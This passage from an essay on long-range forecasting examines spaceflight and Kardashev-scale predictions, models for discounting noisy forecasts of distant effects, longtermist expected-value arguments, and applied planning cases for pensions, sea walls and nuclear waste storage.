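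The forecast date also depends on how the milestone is defined. Kardashev originally set Type I near the power people already used in 1964, so by his standard humanity reached it long ago. Millis uses all the sunlight reaching Earth's surface, which he puts at 2.1 × 10^16 watts, about twice Sagan's figure. If power use grows 1.89% a year, this difference alone adds 40 years.

The forecast for 2371 also conflicts with the limit on waste heat. Nuclear power would by then supply about half of the 10^16 watts. Spread over the Earth's surface, its heat would come to almost 10 watts per square metre, more than three times the present human warming effect. By a rough calculation, this would warm the planet by about 7°C even if people emitted no greenhouse gases. Humanity could avoid this by using much of the energy in space or relying more on solar power, but the model includes neither. This physical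 limit therefore casts more doubt on 2371 than a better estimate of the growth rate would, even though it gives no alternative date.

### Dating a mission to Jupiter

Jiang's group has also predicted when people will first fly to the outer planets. Jiang, Rosen and Fahy (2021), in *Avoiding the "Great Filter"*, gave launch years of 2076 for Jupiter and 2086 for Saturn. A new model in *Impact of Economic Constraints on the Projected Timeframe for Human-Crewed Deep Space Exploration* (2022) gave 2103 and 2132. The new dates were 27 and 46 years later because the researchers had used a different curve, and nothing in spaceflight had changed enough to explain the delay.

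The 2021 paper presents computing power as the factor that limits space missions. For Jupiter and Saturn, however, computing power does not affect the date. The researchers take the year a robotic probe first set off to fly past the planet and add

12.824 ln *D* + 86.532

years, where *D* is the distance from Earth's orbit in astronomical units (one is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). For Jupiter, *D* is 3.95 and the formula gives 104 years. Adding this to 1972, when Pioneer 10 launched, gives 2076. The computing power for that year comes from a separate curve afterwards.

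Only two points determine the formula. The first is the Moon, where people followed robots after ten years. The second is a crewed flight to Mars, which hasn't happened yet but which the researchers assume will launch in 2038. If it launches in 2048 instead, the same method moves the Jupiter date to 2091, so each year of delay for Mars delays Jupiter by a year and a half.

The 2022 paper multiplies NASA's budget by the number of American research papers on deep space, and adds up the result over time. It uses the same Moon landing and assumed date for Mars as the earlier paper. It doesn't adjust the budget for inflation, so rising prices account for some of the budget's growth. It also tests later dates for Mars, and gives a range of 2129 to 2153 for Saturn, all later than the earlier paper's 2086. A range that allows for uncertainty about one input can therefore be much too narrow if the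 choice of model matters more.

These forecasts can at least be checked early. If nobody has left for Mars by the end of 2038, both sets of dates lose one of their two fixed points, decades before anyone is due to leave for Jupiter.

### One forecast rewritten four ways

In 2021, *Futurists have their heads in the clouds* predicted a city on Mars by 2050, despite recommending caution. A group of companies would found the city with NASA's support, and it would probably begin under American government. Its economy would grow explosively, with most jobs in science, construction or tourism. The forecast gives no probability and no minimum size for a city, and any of half a dozen details could be wrong. The numbers in the following versions are rough judgments, meant to illustrate the form.

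As a bound, it could read:

> At the end of 2050, no more than 3,000 people will be living on Mars.

If ten people left in 2033 and the number doubled at every later opportunity, about every 26 months, eight groups totalling 2,550 people would arrive before the end of 2050. Faster growth could exceed this bound, which is not a physical limit. But faster growth would be noticeable early, because it would send more than the 80 travellers that doubling allows in 2039.

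As a range, it could read:

> There is an 80% chance that the first people will land on Mars between 2036 and 2070.

This version forecasts the landing that has to come before a city, instead of the city itself. The range is wide because famous space projects have typically run about five years late, and several are still unfinished. There is a 10% chance that the landing happens before the range and a 10% chance that it happens after the range or never.

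As a conditional forecast, it could read:

> If an uncrewed ship large enough to carry people lands safely on Mars by the end of 2033, there is a 60% chance that people will land there by the end of 2042. If none does, the chance is 20%.

Readers will know by 2034 which half applies, and can score it nine years later. They can also check whether the forecaster's numbers are consistent. If the uncrewed landing has a 30% chance, the overall chance of people landing by 2042 is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%, which is compatible with the range above.

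As a scenario, it could read:

> In 2050 an American company runs a base on Mars with 200 residents. US law applies inside the buildings, but no country owns the ground. The company goes bankrupt a year before the next supply ships can leave.

This version keeps some of the original detail but corrects the essay's claim that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty would put the new territory under the control of the country that launched the settlers. The treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, though they keep authority over their own spacecraft and crews. Nobody could give the scenario a Brier score, but a government could use it to decide, before licensing a base, who must pay for the next ship.

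## Deciding how much weight a distant forecast should carry

Whether a forecast can change a decision depends on the decision as well as on the forecast. A government that licenses a Mars base could learn from a scenario in which the operator goes bankrupt, even without knowing how likely that is. By contrast, the forecast that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 is accurate but useless to most people, and no pension fund will change its plans because of it.

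Suppose a city can spend $20 million to prevent a flood that would cost $10 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of the flood is above 0.2%, because 0.2% of $10 billion is $20 million. A forecast of between 1% and 5% is very imprecise, but it is enough to justify the spending. If the range were 0.05% to 1%, the city would have a reason to pay for a better forecast.

### Pulling a noisy forecast back towards a prior

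The economist Duncan Webb built a model of how far to trust forecasts of distant effects. In Webb (2021), *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, a person who wants to do good starts with a prior, meaning what they would believe about an action's effect without any forecast. They then receive a forecast of the effect in each future year. Each forecast is the true effect plus a random error, and the errors get larger further into the future. The best estimate is a weighted average of the forecast and the prior, and the weight on the forecast is

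σ² / (σ² + *f*(*t*))

Here σ² is the variance of the prior, which measures how widely the person expects effects to vary, and *f*(*t*) is the variance of the error *t* years ahead.

If the prior variance is 1 and the error variance grows by 0.1 a year, the forecast's weight is 0.5 at 10 years, 0.09 at 100 and 0.03 at 300. If the prior is that the action has no effect and the forecast is that it will save 100 lives every year, the best estimate is 50 lives in year 10, 9 in year 100 and 3 in year 300.

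A forecast with a low weight can still matter if the stakes are large enough. With these numbers, a benefit 100 years away counts as much as one 10 years away if it is forecast to be five and a half times as large. The total value of a benefit that lasts forever also keeps growing, though slowly. The first 100 years count for as much as 24 years of certain benefit, and the next 9,900 years add only another 45. If the error variance grew with the square of time instead, with the same value at 10 years, the entire future would count for less than 16 years of certain benefit.

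The formula assumes that the prior and the errors both follow bell curves. Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, proves that noisier forecasts should also move people less under a broader class of priors, roughly those that are symmetric with one peak and no heavy tails. Someone who expects AI to turn out either wonderfully or terribly has a prior with two peaks, which the proof does not cover.

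### How fast the noise grows

In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, David Rhys Bernard tried to measure how forecast errors grow over time. He used eight randomised trials of programmes in poorer countries, including cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. Researchers had followed the participants for 5 to 20 years, so Bernard could predict the later results from the earlier ones and check his predictions.

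Forecasters may avoid the hardest questions at long range, so Bernard compared predictions of the same result made at different horizons. For example, he could predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years using two years of data, a horizon of eight years, or using six years of data, a horizon of four.

The error variance grew by only 0.0009 a year, in units based on how much people in the trials differed from one another. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are consistent with no growth. With a prior variance of 0.054, taken from the true effects in the trials, a 20-year forecast would still get about 75% of the weight. The table shows the results when Bernard extends the estimate further.

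| Growth of the error variance | Years until the weight is 10% | Years until the weight is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, at the central estimate | 561 | 6,168 |
| Steady, at the top of the confidence interval | 158 | 1,735 |
| Speeding up over time | 68 | 337 |
| Slowing down over time | 13,276 | 484,318 |

The central figure of 561 years is 28 times the longest follow-up in the data. The last two rows depend on curves that Bernard chose because he had too little data to estimate them. The trials show that some predictions lose accuracy slowly over two decades, but they provide little evidence about what happens over centuries. They also measured the effects of aid programmes, which may be much easier to predict than the effects of general AI.

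Two of the model's assumptions matter as much as the growth rate. Bernard keeps the prior variance fixed, but people are usually less sure about the distant future even before they see a forecast. If the prior variance grew in proportion to the error variance, the weight would never fall. The model also assumes that forecasts are right on average. Bernard's predictions of the benefits were too low, and he could correct them only because he knew the results, which nobody can know yet for a forecast about 2300.

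### When a huge payoff depends on a lasting effect

The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody acting rationally would rely on "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most". Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests this view on an action whose effect could last. A philanthropist with $1 million can spend it on public health, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected value of reducing the risk is

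*p* × ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ *n*(*t*)) e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *t* is the number of years after 3022. Tarsney ignores any benefit before that date and adds up the value until the last stars burn out, in about 10^14 years.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | How much the money raises humanity's chance of surviving until 3022 | 2 × 10^−14 |
| *v*ₑ | Yearly value of civilisation on Earth | 6 billion years of healthy life |
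| *v*ₛ | Yearly value of civilisation around each settled star | 300 million years of healthy life |
| *n*(*t*) | Number of stars people have settled | Expansion at a tenth of the speed of light |
| *r* | Yearly rate of events that cancel the effect | Unknown |

An event cancels the effect if the world would afterwards be the same whether or not the philanthropist had acted. For example, a later catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, or a new intelligent species might replace humans if they had died out. The term e^(−*rt*) is the chance that no such event has happened by year *t*.

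Reducing extinction risk beats public health if *r*, the yearly rate of cancelling events, is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years. If people never settle other stars, *r* has to be below 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks the first condition is plausible but far from certain, and the second extremely demanding.

The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption about *r*, which matters so much because of space settlement. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, at least within the Milky Way, so cutting *r* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the expected value by 10,000. Without settlement, the same change multiplies it by only 10. The date of settlement hardly matters, since starting 500 years later lowers the threshold only from 0.000135 to about 0.000133. The philanthropist needs to know whether people will ever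 settle the stars and how long civilisations last, two things that are much harder to forecast than a landing on Mars.

Tarsney deliberately chose a low value for *p*. With a *p* 5,000 times higher and 100 times as much value on Earth, reducing extinction risk would have a higher expected value than public health even without space settlement, as long as *r* was below 0.006. He also shows that small probabilities can be enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is no more than one in a million. Reducing extinction risk then has at least 47 times the expected value of public health. But this result depends on a future that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and in which the money has a 2 in 10^14 chance of making the difference. Someone could reasonably refuse to base a decision on such odds, and Tarsney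 regards this as a serious worry about his own result.

### Whether to pay for better long-range prediction

Many decisions are easier than the philanthropist's because people can change them later. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, model someone who has to keep adjusting to changing conditions, such as a firm facing uncertain prices. Each period, this person receives new forecasts for all future periods. Adjusting costs money, and the cost rises with the square of the change, so one change of ten units costs ten times as much as ten changes of one unit. Long-range forecasts therefore have some value because they allow the person to adjust gradually.

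Millner and Heyen then imagine that the person can divide a fixed amount of forecasting accuracy between near and distant periods. The person puts most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into anything more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment is expensive. Distant periods eventually become near ones, and the person can then use a good short-range forecast to correct an earlier mistake.

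A period in this model is the time between forecast updates, not a year. If a planner gets new information only every 25 years, four periods span a century. The model ignores what it costs to improve each kind of forecast. Millner and Heyen point out that better measurements can often improve short-range forecasts, while improving long-range ones often requires new science.

The advice does not apply to decisions that people can make only once. AEA's *How valuable are long-run predictions?* (2021) explains that a farmer who has planted the wrong crop can't change it halfway through the season. For other decisions, Antony Millner tells planners to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust". But the model leaves out irreversible disasters, so it can't show that waiting is safe when a mistake might be permanent.

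### A pension promise over 40 years

A person who starts work in 2026 might retire in 2066. If their pension is paid from invested savings, an end to ageing would raise its cost by less than one might expect. At an interest rate of 3% above inflation, paying a pension for 20 years takes a fund of about 15 times the yearly payment. If the current trend added seven years to retirement, the fund would need to be about 18 times the yearly payment. If ageing ended and the yearly risk of death stayed at 1 in 2,000, it would need to be about 33 times.

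At 1% interest, the figure is 18 for 20 years and 95 for an end to ageing. General AI could therefore matter as much as an end to ageing, because it might speed up economic growth and raise interest rates. It could also hurt state pensions that rely on wage taxes, if more income went to the owners of machines. A theory of quantum gravity or a city on Mars would make almost no difference.

A pension system that governments can revise is better here than a more accurate forecast for 2066. In 2025 Denmark's parliament raised the state pension age to 70 from 2040, under a system that reviews the age every five years to account for rising life expectancy. That gives people fifteen years' notice, or three review periods, which is well within the range where Millner and Heyen find forecasts most valuable. But people need to be able to rely on a pension, and someone aged 75 can't easily go back to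 work. The government should therefore announce the rule for changing the pension age in advance and apply most changes to people who still have time to prepare.

### A sea wall meant to last 100 years

A city can build a high wall now, build a low one and replace it if necessary, or build a low one on foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later. These invented costs are in millions of dollars, and the last column assumes a 40% chance that the sea rises fast.

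| Design | Sea rises slowly | Sea rises fast | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wall now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Low wall, replaced if necessary | 60 | 180 | 108 |
| Low wall on strong foundations | 70 | 120 | 90 |

Strong foundations are the cheapest choice as long as the chance of a fast rise is between about 14% and 60%, so the city doesn't need a precise forecast. With a perfect forecast, the city would build the right wall the first time, at an average cost of 76 million. That would save 24 million if the city had only the first two designs to choose from, but 14 million if it could also use strong foundations.

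The city does need enough warning. If planning and raising the wall takes 15 years, and the sea rises 20 millimetres a year, the water will rise 30 centimetres before the work is finished. The wall needs at least that much spare height, and the most useful forecast covers about the next 15 years.

General AI is the milestone most likely to affect the choice. If it made robotic construction cheap, starting with a low wall and raising it later would be more attractive. AI might also help people remove carbon dioxide from the air, but the sea would keep rising for a long time, so the city would still need a wall. A collapse would favour building a high wall at the start, because the city could become too poor to raise a low one later.

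The choice of where to build new homes is harder to reverse, because people may live behind the wall for centuries. Even with low emissions, the sea could rise by as much as 3.1 metres by 2300. That forecast is too vague for choosing the height of a wall, but it is still a reason for a city not to build its next district on the lowest land.

### A nuclear waste store meant to last 10,000 years

The example of Webb's model, which uses invented numbers, gives a forecast 10,000 years ahead a weight of 0.1%. That may be too high for a forecast of who will govern New Mexico, but it is far too low for a forecast of how much plutonium will be left, which can be calculated from its half-life. Engineers should therefore weight each forecast separately, and design a store that relies on rock and radioactive decay rather than guards.

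Most milestones would not change that design. General AI might produce a way to destroy the waste, which would be a reason to delay sealing the store. Advanced drilling robots might make it easier to break in by accident, which would be a reason to choose a site with nothing worth drilling for. If ageing ended, some people who knew about the store might live for a thousand years or more, but that would still leave most of the 10,000 years to cover.

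Engineers can revise the plan only early on. French law requires that the deep waste store planned near Bure remain reversible for at least 100 years, so that future generations can change their minds. But keeping the waste accessible requires a society that can look after it, and that society could collapse before anyone seals the store. Once sealed, the store has to work without further help.

It is therefore worth paying for better forecasts of groundwater and rock movement, but probably not of distant societies, since disagreement among the experts on the American store barely affected its planning.

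### If nobody knows whether the effect is good or bad

A sceptic can accept all these calculations and still object that people don't know whether their actions will make the distant future better or worse. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) raise and answer this objection in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. If an action is equally likely to save or end a trillion lives, its expected value is zero, and it is still zero if the number is a quadrillion. Tarsney's model does not address this problem, because it assumes that the action makes survival more likely and that survival is good.

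Greaves and colleagues reply that some effects have a clear direction because they lead to states that last, such as human extinction. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green. Nobody can predict the ball's path, but if it falls into a hole it will stay there. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence could cut this century's risk of an extinction-level impact from one in a million to one in two million. If we expect 100 trillion people to live in the future, the defence would save 50 million lives on average, at $400 each.

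The asteroid example is less clear than it looks, because a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it, as Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994. If the risk of misuse raised the yearly risk of extinction by even one in 100 million, it would cancel the benefit within 50 years. Greaves and colleagues also accept that preventing extinction is not clearly good on every moral view, for example if future lives are mostly bad.

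*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) offers a better answer by separating two kinds of ignorance. Leaving home a minute later may change whom people meet and which children are born, but no amount of research would show whether the result is better or worse. Since there is no reason to expect one more than the other, people can ignore such effects. The effect of population size on technological progress is also uncertain, but research might improve the estimate. Lewis argues that when the stakes are large, this kind of uncertainty is a reason to investigate.

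Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, so its expected value is zero. A study that is always right, but uses resources that could have done 10 units of good elsewhere, raises the expected value to 40 because the project goes ahead only if it is good. If the study is right only 60% of the time, the expected value is still zero. Lewis's answer therefore works only where research can do noticeably better than chance, and nobody can check whether it does for effects centuries away.

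The objection is weak against the sea wall or the waste store, because planners can compare designs by how well they prevent a known harm. Planners still need to investigate some side effects, such as whether a wall encourages people to build on low land and so makes an eventual flood worse, but a city can study this within a few decades. The objection is much stronger against trying to bring a milestone forward. Ending ageing sooner would save many lives, but it might also keep a dictator in power for centuries, and no trial of the treatment would show which effect was larger.
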